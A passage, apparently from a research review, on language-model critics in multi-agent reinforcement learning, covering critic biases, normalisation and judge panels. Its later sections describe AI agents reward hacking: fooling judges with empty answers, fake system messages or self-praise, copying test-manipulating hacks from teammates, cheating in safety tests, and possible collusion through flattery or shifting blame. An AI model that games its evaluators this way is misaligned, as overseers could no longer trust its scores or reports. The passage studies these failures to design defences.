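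Critics can easily produce such gaps because they score each role by different standards. At the best checkpoint of MAPPA's data-science team, the Analyst averaged 7.2 out of 10 and the Data Engineer 5.1.

### How teammates adapt to a mistake

Errors also spread in a slower way, as agents adapt to a teammate that has learned from bad scores. Suppose a planner can write short or long plans, and a database agent can get used to either. The team's success rate depends on the combination of the length the planner writes and the length the database agent is used to.

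| | Database agent used to short plans | Database agent used to long plans |
|---|---|---|
| Short plans | 80% | 50% |
| Long plans | 40% | 60% |

The team starts with short plans and succeeds 80% of the time. The critic is biased towards long plans, so the planner learns to write them and success falls to 40%. The database agent then adapts to the long plans, which raises success to 60%.

Suppose someone then corrects the bias. The planner still has no reason to return to short plans, because that would lower success from 60% to 50%. The database agent has no reason to change either. Every score is now correct, but the team may remain 20 points below where it started, stuck like the agents that settle for the safe 7 in the climbing game. Someone who checked only the database agent's scores would find nothing wrong, because the critic judged that agent correctly throughout.

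Feng and colleagues observed a real team getting stuck, although its rewards came from correct answers rather than a critic. In this team, one agent decides whether to call a search agent or let an answering agent respond. With pooled normalisation, the team learned to stop calling the search agent. An agent that is no longer called can't improve, so its teammates have even less reason to call it. The team's average score over seven sets of questions was 28.0, compared with 43.8 with separate normalisation for each agent.

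Feng and colleagues blame overly large updates for this collapse. They report that normalising each agent separately improved search scores by 15.2% overall, but about three quarters of the gain comes from the team that collapsed. In the other three search comparisons, the gains were between 1 and 2.4 points.

### Did MAPPA's critic favour regression tasks?

The best-documented case of possible critic bias during team training is in MAPPA. Its data-science team worked on regression tasks, where the answer is a number, and classification tasks, where it is a category. Li and colleagues noticed that the critic scored all three agents higher on regression tasks. Each gap in the table is the average regression score minus the average classification score, on the 10-point scale.

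| | Before training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Engineer's score gap | +1.15 | +1.40 | +1.67 |
| Modeler's score gap | +0.51 | +1.06 | +1.02 |
| Analyst's score gap | +1.80 | +1.17 | +0.77 |
| Successful classification attempts | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Successful regression attempts | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, classification success fell from 56% to 44%. Regression success stayed at 88%, and the average error of successful regression attempts fell from 6.9% to 5.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to exploit the critic's preference and specialised in regression.

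The agents can't choose their tasks, however, so a critic that adds a point to every regression score gives them no reason to work differently on either kind of task. To exploit the preference, they would have to make a classification task look like regression, for example by predicting numbers instead of categories. Li and colleagues don't describe any agents doing this.

The agents may also have deserved their higher scores on regression. Before training, they succeeded in 63% of regression attempts and only 44% of classification attempts, so an accurate critic would have scored regression higher too. Li and colleagues link the Data Engineer's growing gap to the specialisation, but an accurate critic would have widened the gap if classification work got worse for some other reason. The Analyst's gap, by contrast, shrank by more than half over the whole run.

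The critic's instructions also treat classification and regression differently. In classification, an Analyst whose predictions are barely better than guessing can get at most 3 points. In regression, the limit depends on the typical error as a percentage of the range of true values. An Analyst that predicts the average for every case has an error of about 29% if the values are evenly spread, and can still get 6 points. If the values cluster around the middle, it can get 8.

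This rule could explain part of the Analyst's gap, but it doesn't apply to the other two agents. It also gives the Analyst a stronger incentive to improve in classification, where the limit rises from 3 to 9, than in regression, where it rises from 6 to 9. Higher scores for a kind of task therefore don't necessarily mean a stronger incentive to improve at it.

The decline may be chance, since it is only two attempts out of sixteen. If each attempt had an even chance of success, a second evaluation would have at least two fewer successes than the first about 30% of the time. Li and colleagues also picked the earlier checkpoint because its overall success rate was highest, which makes a later fall more likely. But their curves show classification worsening over a longer period, so some of the decline may be real.

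The critic could have contributed to a real decline through MAPPA's pooled normalisation. With pooling, the gap in scores encourages much of what the agents write in regression tasks and discourages much of what they write in classification tasks. These effects cancel on average, but they leave noise when the number of rollouts is finite, and PPO's limit on each update can prevent them from cancelling exactly. Li and colleagues could test this by repeating the training with scores normalised separately for each kind of task. If classification still declined, the gap wasn't the cause.

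### Which roles would a biased critic favour?

Researchers have measured the biases of language-model judges mostly on single answers and conversations, so the effects on a team are inferred. A critic's developers can still use these inferences to decide which roles to check first.

Position bias varies greatly between models. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the answer in its favoured position 50.2% of the time, while the small model Qwen 3 8B did so 69.2% of the time. A critic that reads a whole rollout could similarly favour the agent whose work comes first or last. If the agents always appear in the same order, the same role benefits every time, so the error mostly adds a constant to that role's reward. MAPPA's critic avoids direct comparisons between agents because it scores one action at a time.

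The last agent may get too much credit for another reason. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a tendency to check whether the final conclusion is correct and overlook faulty reasoning on the way there. After a success, this would favour the agent that gives the answer and protect a planner whose bad reasoning happened to do no harm. After a failure, the last agent would get too much of the blame. This fits TraceElephant's results, in which models found far more of the decisive mistakes at the end of a record than at the beginning.

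*BiasScope* also lists a preference for a positive or negative tone. If a critic favours positive messages, an agent whose job is to find faults would score lower than one that proposes solutions. The fault-finding agent could raise its score by objecting less often, so this would be a behavioural bias.

A preference for long answers would favour planners and agents that write drafts over an agent that only gives the final answer, and would encourage every agent to write more. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in the 21 models. The correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's choice was at most about 0.01, though they used only one set of instructions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions.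 In MAPPA, the larger model's responses became shorter during training, so a preference for length evidently didn't dominate there.

Recent models still clearly favour their own answers. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. For every answer, Ansari and colleagues took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model can't appear biased just because its answers are good.

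All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The effect persisted without a scoring rubric and weakened only slightly when the judges could see who wrote each answer. In conversations with simulated patients, it was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

More objective criteria don't stop language-model judges from favoring their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no criteria that a program can check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if they had written it themselves.

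In a team of different models, an agent that runs on the critic's own model would therefore have an advantage. The other agents might also learn to write like the critic, since the judges favoured their own answers even without knowing who wrote them. If all the agents are copies of the critic's model, they may benefit about equally, and the bias is then closer to a constant offset in everyone's reward. MAPPA used a Gemini critic with Qwen and DeepSeek agents, so this bias should matter less there than in SEPO, where agents rate their own work.

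### What can normalisation fix?

Normalising each agent's scores separately removes any offset that applies to a whole role. If the critic always scores the third agent 0.4 too high, that agent's mean also rises by 0.4, so subtracting the mean removes the error from its advantages. This also removes real differences between roles, but that does no harm because training makes comparisons only among an agent's own actions.

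*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) goes further. The team attempts each problem eight times, and the program compares each result only with the same role's other results on that problem. Using this comparison in MAPPA would completely remove its gap between regression and classification. But MAPPA attempts each problem only twice, so it would need more attempts or a coarser grouping, such as one group for each role and kind of task.

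Small groups can amplify noise, however, because dividing by a small standard deviation can turn a trivial difference in scores into a large advantage, as in SEPO. The program can avoid this by subtracting each group's own mean and dividing by the standard deviation of a larger set of scores, but this brings back some of the differences in scale between agents.

No version of normalisation removes a behavioural bias. In the database agent example, the biased critic gives 0.65 for skipping the check and 0.6 for doing it. If a group contains one of each, skipping still gets the positive advantage.

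### Are several critics better than one?

Li and colleagues suggest combining critics from different developers, but they haven't tested this. It would help most if the critics made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, $n$ judges are worth $n$ votes, and if they are identical, the whole panel is worth one. Kohli tested nine models on questions about whether one statement follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, although independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. In the three sets of questions, the best single judge did better than the panel twice and almost equally well once.

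Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger correlations among newer models that judged which of two answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports similar results for judges of product data.

| Panel | Source | Average error correlation | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
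| Six leading models and five small open ones | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of models and prompts | *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |

If the errors of three critics had a correlation of 0.56, averaging their scores would reduce the standard deviation of the error by only 16% compared with one critic. Even an unlimited number of such critics couldn't reduce it by more than 25%. Averaging can't remove the errors that the critics share, and these may be behavioural biases that more rollouts won't remove either.

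These correlations may be somewhat too high. The three leading models in the first row were right about 92% of the time, so wrong labels in the test could account for some of their few shared errors. Human annotators often disagreed on Kohli's questions, so some of the models' errors there may be defensible answers.

Adding weaker critics makes the critics' errors more independent, but doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. On one test, the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time and the three leading models 93.3%. On a safety test, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three leading models 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to choose the voting method. For a team's critic, these could be rollouts in which each agent's contribution has been measured through reruns.

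Using several critics can reduce a bias that only one of them has. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of judges weakened the preference for a judge's own answers but didn't eliminate it. Choosing critics from different model families than the agents would be a sensible further precaution.

A single model can also imitate a panel. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, had several strong models discuss pairs of answers, kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the right verdict, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write such discussions by itself. On a difficult set of pairs, it chose the same answer in 82.6% of cases when the order of the answers changed, against 79.4% for the most consistent of the other systems tested. On an easier set, two of the other systems were slightly more consistent. This takes much less compute than running a panel, but one model writes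 all the voices, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

### Would a critic correct itself?

Li and colleagues also propose giving the critic its past scores and the team's results so that it could detect that it has been scoring regression tasks 1.2 points higher. They haven't tested this either. A short program could calculate this average difference, and normalising scores within each kind of task would remove it without relying on the critic to detect it.

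It is harder to decide whether a gap between scores is a mistake. A critic that lowered its regression scores to match the others might penalise agents for being better at regression. If it changed its standards during training, the agents would also have to learn from scores whose meaning had changed.

History would be more useful for detecting a behavioural bias, because it could show that scores for long messages kept rising while the team's success did not. But longer messages might still be better, so the critic's developers would need to test for the bias directly, by shortening an agent's message without removing any content and having the critic score both versions. They could change the order in which the critic reads the agents' work to test for position bias, and have another model rephrase the message to test whether the critic prefers its own style. These tests don't require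 the team to repeat the task, so developers could run them regularly as the agents' behaviour changes during training.

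## Can the agents learn to exploit the critic?

Training makes any behaviour that raises the critic's score more common, including behaviour that the critic overrates. Agents can therefore end up reward hacking, or raising the reward without doing the task better, even without any intent to deceive. This starts when an agent happens to produce a kind of message that the critic overrates. The next update makes that kind of message more likely, so the agent gets the undeserved reward more often, and later updates reinforce it further.

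An evaluator reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, so a valid proof and an invented argument can receive the same score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training then favours whichever is easier to produce, which is usually the invented argument.

The critic can reward only behavior that the agents try, so a weakness in the critic does no harm if they never find it. Useful behavior can go unrewarded for the same reason. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, agents rarely ask each other useful questions early in training, so the method adds a few demonstrations for them to imitate.

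### Which weakness does training find first?

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted before training which of a judge's weaknesses an agent would exploit. Their judges are language models that check the agent's answer to a mathematics problem against the known answer, then accept or reject it. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no answer. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 types of this text, including stray punctuation, gibberish, unsupported claims to be right and instructions addressed to the judge.

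They measured two rates for each type. The propensity $\hat p$ is how often the agent produces it, and the false-positive rate FPR is how often the judge accepts it. If the agent writes $N$ responses per training step, then

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

is the average number of responses of that type that the judge rewards per step at the start of training.

The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and by itself it produced text matching any of the 14 types in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with examples of the 14 types. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training set, and these shares rotated across three versions of the agent, so that the agent's propensity to produce a type varied independently of how easily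 that type fooled the judge.

Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs. In 24 of them, they trained the three versions with four judges on either hard or easy problems. Nine more tested three other judges on hard problems, and the other three used an agent without planted text. Each run lasted 300 steps with 256 responses per step, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. They counted a type as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

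The agents exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 they first exploited the type with the highest exposure. The type that fooled the judge most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the type that the agent produced most often in only two.

Lyu and colleagues then ran a cleaner test with only two planted types per run, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the two rates gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which type would be exploited first in all six runs. The table shows two of these runs, both with the same judge.

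| Run | Type of text | Agent produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim to be an expert | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | From step 60 |
| A | Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | From step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The judge accepted 90% of empty explanations in both runs. The agent exploited this only in run B, where it produced empty explanations more than twice as often.

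Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, doubling the exposure halved the time before it began, from about 138 steps at an exposure of 2 to about 67 at an exposure of 4. No type with an exposure below 1.92 became established in these runs.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether agents could exploit it. Lyu and colleagues measured six judges, which were right 93% to 99% of the time on the agent's own answers. One was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but agents exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. Fine-tuning made the judge better at checking real answers but much easier to fool with empty ones. Newer judges can also be fooled. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, rejected nearly every type of empty answer but accepted a lone punctuation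 mark on 84.7% of problems.

### Why only hard problems?

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the untrained agent had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven, no type of exploit became established, even with an exposure of up to 9.4. Another comparison used 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, agents exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did they exploit it only on the easy ones.

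GRPO, the update rule in these runs, explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of eight attempts at the same problem, each accepted attempt gets the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If the judge accepts one attempt in eight, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.47, but if it accepts six, each gets only 0.54. On hard problems, an accepted trick is often the only success in its group, so it gets a large advantage. At the start of training, accepted tricks got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

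A trick also helps an agent only if the judges accept it more often than the agent's honest attempts. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses, so text that they accepted 61% of the time was a big improvement for the agent. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67% of all responses, so the same text would gain the agent nothing. The two sets of problems came from partly different sources, which may account for some of the difference.

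A critic should help a team most on long tasks that the team nearly always fails. If the results carry over to teams, which nobody has tested, agents would also gain the most from fooling the critic on these tasks, which would be a problem for the main use of critics in teams.

Partial credit wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a critic gives seven honest but failed attempts 5 out of 10 each and gives 9 to an eighth attempt that fools it. Under GRPO, the eighth attempt gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if the honest attempts had scored 0 and it had scored 1. If the honest attempts instead score 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7, the advantage falls to 1.89. Partial credit therefore offers some protection, but only if the critic gives different scores to different honest failures.

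The study's formula also suggests that a short training run can't show that a critic is safe. MAPPA's mathematics team makes about 64 attempts per step if it tries each of 32 problems twice. An agent that acts once per attempt and has the habits of the agent in run A would have an exposure of only 0.83 to the claim of expertise. Over MAPPA's 106 steps, it would collect about 88 undeserved rewards, and somewhat more as the habit grew. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the exploited types collected between 234 and 804 such rewards before they took hold. The comparison is rough because MAPPA uses a different update rule and a different kind of critic, but a weakness of this size could easily have stayed hidden throughout MAPPA's training.

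The study tested only one small model, working alone on problems with whole-number answers. The 12 runs with exploitation started from just three versions of that model, and the three runs without planted text showed no exploitation. The formula therefore predicts which known weakness an agent will exploit first, once the agent already produces the text fairly often. It can't predict how agents come to produce such text or identify a trick that nobody has listed.

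### Flaws that resemble good work

Most critics grade the quality of the work rather than compare an answer with a known one, so agents can exploit them with text that looks reasonable. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving a judge known flaws. One language model scored each answer against a written rubric. A second call to the same model checked for one feature, which was either certain words, phrases that wish the reader well, praise for the answer itself, or a specific layout. If the feature was present, the program added 0.5 to the reward. Because the program recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, Wang and colleagues could tell when the reward rose but the rubric score did not.

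They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two kinds of task, and the model exploited the flaw in six of the eight settings. The odds ratio in the table compares how often good and bad answers contained the feature during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a lower value means it was rarer in good answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Test score |
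|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Untrained model | – | – | 31.7 |
| | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| | Layout | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical questions | Untrained model | – | – | 42.8 |
| | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| | Good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
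| | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

On both tasks, the model found a flaw sooner when the feature was more common in good answers. Training that rewards good answers also reinforces features that tend to accompany them, so the feature spreads before the model has gained much from the flaw. In the exposure study's terms, learning the task raises the propensity.

On both tasks, self-praise was the last exploit to appear and did the most damage. A researcher who stopped either run at step 400 would have concluded that the judge's tendency to reward self-praise was harmless. Two cases are too few to show that late exploits are generally worse, but they are another reason not to trust a short trial.

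Exploitation may be easier in this experiment than in practice, because a fixed bonus for one feature is larger and more consistent than most natural biases. But natural critics have many biases at once, and the "clean" judge in this experiment was also a language model that may have had biases of its own.

An optimiser can also exploit a judge without training any weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rewrites the instructions of another that reviews contracts. A judge checked whether the reviewer's explanations matched those of human experts, and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the instructions so that every explanation began with a passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer's precision in finding real defects did not change.

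This matters for methods such as LangMARL, which improve a team by rewriting its prompts according to the critic's comments. A reinforcement learning agent has to find the phrases that the critic scores highly by chance, but an optimiser that reads the comments may be able to work out those phrases directly. Wahi's system had a single reviewer rather than a team, so its relevance to LangMARL is an inference.

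### Can one agent's trick spread to its teammates?

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that agents copy reward hacking from each other even without further training. The researchers first trained small coding models against a flawed test program. The models had read about how such programs work, and they learned to make the tests report success for code that didn't solve the problem. The researchers then showed these models' code to 14 other language models and had them write programs for different tasks. They counted a program as a confirmed hack if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check.

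One of the trained models hacked using a support file that resembled ordinary testing code. After reading ten of its programs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Most of the open models also stayed close to zero, some perhaps because they couldn't reproduce the trick. A second trained model used a cruder trick that looked out of place in a solution, and the other models copied it much less often.

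The trick also spread through the agents' shared memory and from planners to coders. When the model that had learned the support-file trick wrote plans instead of code, every coder Hu and colleagues tested carried out some of its hacks, in up to 41% of problems. With an untrained planner, the highest rate was 1%.

Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents, in which each agent read $k$ passing programs by the one before it. Let $x$ be the share of hacks among those programs. When $x$ is small, an agent has a probability of about $kx$ of reading one. Suppose it then writes a hack with probability $\theta_1$, and its ordinary code passes with probability $u_0$. The share of hacks among its own passing programs is then about

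$$x' \approx \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x.$$

The trick spreads if the fraction is above 1 and dies out below 1. With five programs to read and a 10% chance of copying, the fraction is 0.63 for agents that solve 80% of tasks honestly and 1.25 for agents that solve 40%. Hard tasks therefore help hacks spread as well as take hold, because fewer honest solutions dilute them. In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks over the full set of tasks, but in several chains on hard tasks the hacks persisted after the original source had left. Along some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, hacks became more common, and code comments justified them more often and more persuasively.

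These agents fooled a test program rather than a critic, and spread the trick by imitation, without any weight updates. But the result suggests how a team could overcome the low natural propensities in the study by Lyu and colleagues. If one agent happens to find something that the critic overrates, its teammates read it and may copy it, which raises their own exposure. Training would then reinforce the trick in every agent that copied it. Reading a teammate's work would thus have the same effect as the planted examples in the experiment. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it on a team trained by a critic.

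Large models may need less help to start cheating. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. The rate differs widely between developers, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. These figures measure how often agents cheat, not how often they fool a critic, but Gemini's rate is far higher than that of the small Qwen model, which gave 19 suspicious responses in 174,760.

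Team members could also exploit a critic together. An agent might praise a teammate's draft, blame an earlier agent for its own mistake, or leave a teammate's mistake out of its report. Researchers do not appear to have documented agents raising a separate critic's scores in these ways. The closest case is the version of CoMAS without a scorer, in which the agents learned to approve every solution. Those agents controlled each other's rewards directly, whereas a separate critic can give a low score to work the agents approve.

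The way the critic assigns rewards determines which of these behaviours would benefit an agent. If the critic divides a fixed total, an agent gains when a teammate gets less, so blaming teammates is the obvious trick. If it scores each agent separately, covering for a teammate gains the agent nothing unless it also makes the agent's own work look better. Flattery would be the easiest to learn, since language models already praise other people's work readily. Developers could test now whether a critic rewards flattery by adding or removing praise in recorded rollouts and comparing the scores.

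### Let the verifier decide

The most direct defence is to make a verifier's result count for more than the critic's opinion. For example, the reward could be

$$r = V + 0.2\,c,$$

where $V$ is 1 for a correct final result and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the critic's score between 0 and 1. Any successful attempt then earns more than any failed one, as with SEPO's bounded adjustment.

This protects well when some attempts succeed. When all of them fail, the update depends entirely on the critic's scores, as in SEPO. Suppose the critic gives seven failed attempts 0.5 each and gives 1 to an eighth that exploits it. The seven get a reward of 0.1 and the eighth gets 0.2, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the eighth has an advantage of 2.47. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same advantage if the critic scored all eight alike.

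Leaving out that division helps a lot, because the correct answer would then get an advantage of 0.875, ten times the trick's 0.0875. But a team that never succeeds would still learn the trick, only more slowly. The program could instead count the critic's score only when the final result is correct. The agents would then gain nothing by fooling the critic in a failed attempt, but they would also lose the partial credit that makes a critic attractive on hard tasks. No choice of weights avoids this conflict, because the critic's score adds the most information when the verifier doesn't provide any.

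The verifier also has to be sound, even when it seems objective. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the reward came from running tests, and the agents learned to manipulate the tests.

Score caps are a milder version of the same idea. MAPPA caps the Analyst's score so that persuasive writing can't earn a high score for useless predictions, but the cap doesn't cover the other two agents. It is also only an instruction, which the critic may not follow, and Wahi found that instructions of this kind did little. When he told a judge of code quality to limit the score of programs with certain serious faults, its exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 44.4% to 46.3% in one round and fell from 44.4% to 42.6% in another. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. It would be safer for the training program to apply the cap after the critic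 replies, since a measured accuracy needs no interpretation.

### Look for weaknesses before and during training

Developers can use the exposure formula as an audit. They have the agents attempt some tasks, count how often each known type of suspicious text appears, and measure how often the critic overrates it. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 responses, about 5% of those in one training run, to estimate how often the text appears. In a team, developers would have to repeat the count for each role, because a planner and an analyst write different things and the critic may judge them differently.

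An audit can show which weakness to fix first, but fixing it may achieve little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues had a program reject the type of text that the agent had originally exploited. The agent moved on to another type, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. The agent can also switch types without any fix. In three of the four two-type runs where it first exploited the type that the judge accepted less often, it later switched to the other. Once the first type fills most of the agent's responses, a response can score above average only by using a type that the judge accepts even more often. A sensible audit would therefore cover every type with substantial exposure and repeat the measurement during training.

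Choosing a more resistant critic removes many weaknesses at once. One of the seven judges, a small model called xVerify that only checks answers, accepted each type of exploit on at most 0.4% of problems, and agents never exploited it. xVerify is resistant because it compares each answer with a known one. A critic that judges whether a plan was helpful has no known answer to compare against.

Audits can't find tricks that nobody has thought of, so developers also need to compare the critic's scores with the team's true results during training. A score that rises without better results is the clearest warning sign that the agents are exploiting the critic. Li and colleagues make the same point about MAPPA, and recommend also watching the agents' behaviour, such as response length and how often they use tools. In MAPPA's data-science run, the Data Engineer's average score fell from 5.4 to 5.1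 while the team's successes rose, then climbed to 5.6 as the successes declined. These changes are too small to prove that the Data Engineer was exploiting the critic, but its score clearly didn't track the team's progress.

True results are scarce where critics are most useful, but this kind of check needs only a small set of tasks with known answers that the agents never train on. Wahi also suggests adding a few tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. In his system, some agents found stored copies of the expected answers and passed all 47 tests, including one that, by mistake, had no legitimate solution. Without access to those files, one of these agents passed 68.1% of the tests.

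A language model can also search the training records for exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses, guesses what has changed, and checks the guess by counting. The agent wasn't told which flaw the judge had, but it found the exploit in all six runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the exploit in three runs. Because all six runs contained an exploit, these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

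Asking the agents themselves is less reliable. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models about their own attempts to cheat, they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, telling agents not to cheat delayed and reduced reward hacking during training but didn't prevent it.

Hu and colleagues found that separate agents that reviewed the work before the team submitted it blocked most copied hacks, but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed tests. A critic that reads the output of an agent's tools could be misled in the same way.

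### Tracing the result backwards

Li and colleagues propose changing MAPPA to tie the critic's scores to the actual outcome. The critic currently receives information about the final result only when it scores the last agent's final action, so earlier work can earn a high score just by looking helpful. In their proposal, which they call reward backpropagation and have not tested, the critic would make a second pass after the attempt.

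The second pass starts with the final result and the last action. The critic explains how much of the result that action accounts for and passes the unexplained remainder to the action before it, and so on back to the first. Each action $t$ ends up with a share $\Delta_t$ of the credit or blame, and the shares should roughly add up to the value of the result. The reward combines this share with the original score $p_t$:

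$$f_t = \alpha\,p_t + \beta\,\Delta_t.$$

Suppose a Problem Solver writes an impressive but mistaken draft. The critic first gives it 0.9, but the team fails, and the failure is worth −1. If the second pass assigns −0.8 to the draft and both weights are 1, the draft's reward falls to 0.1. An agent that has learned only to impress the critic would lose most of what it gained.

Li and colleagues expect this to make the rewards more robust to exploitation. It would limit how much undeserved credit the team can collect, because the critic can only divide blame after a failed attempt. But the critic still decides each agent's share. If the draft persuades the critic to assign it only −0.2, its reward is 0.7, and a teammate takes the other −0.8. The shares still add up to −1, so the check on the total wouldn't reveal the mistake. Agents might then learn to avoid blame rather than to look good,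 which is worse for the teammate that receives the blame.

The order of the second pass could add another error. Language models already tend to blame the agent where a failure becomes visible, and the second pass considers that agent first. If the critic finds a plausible explanation there, it will assign little blame to the earlier agent that caused the problem. Developers could measure how serious this is by taking a sample of failed attempts, replacing the action that received the most blame, and letting the team finish again. If the team succeeded no more often than after replacing some other action, the critic would be blaming the wrong actions.
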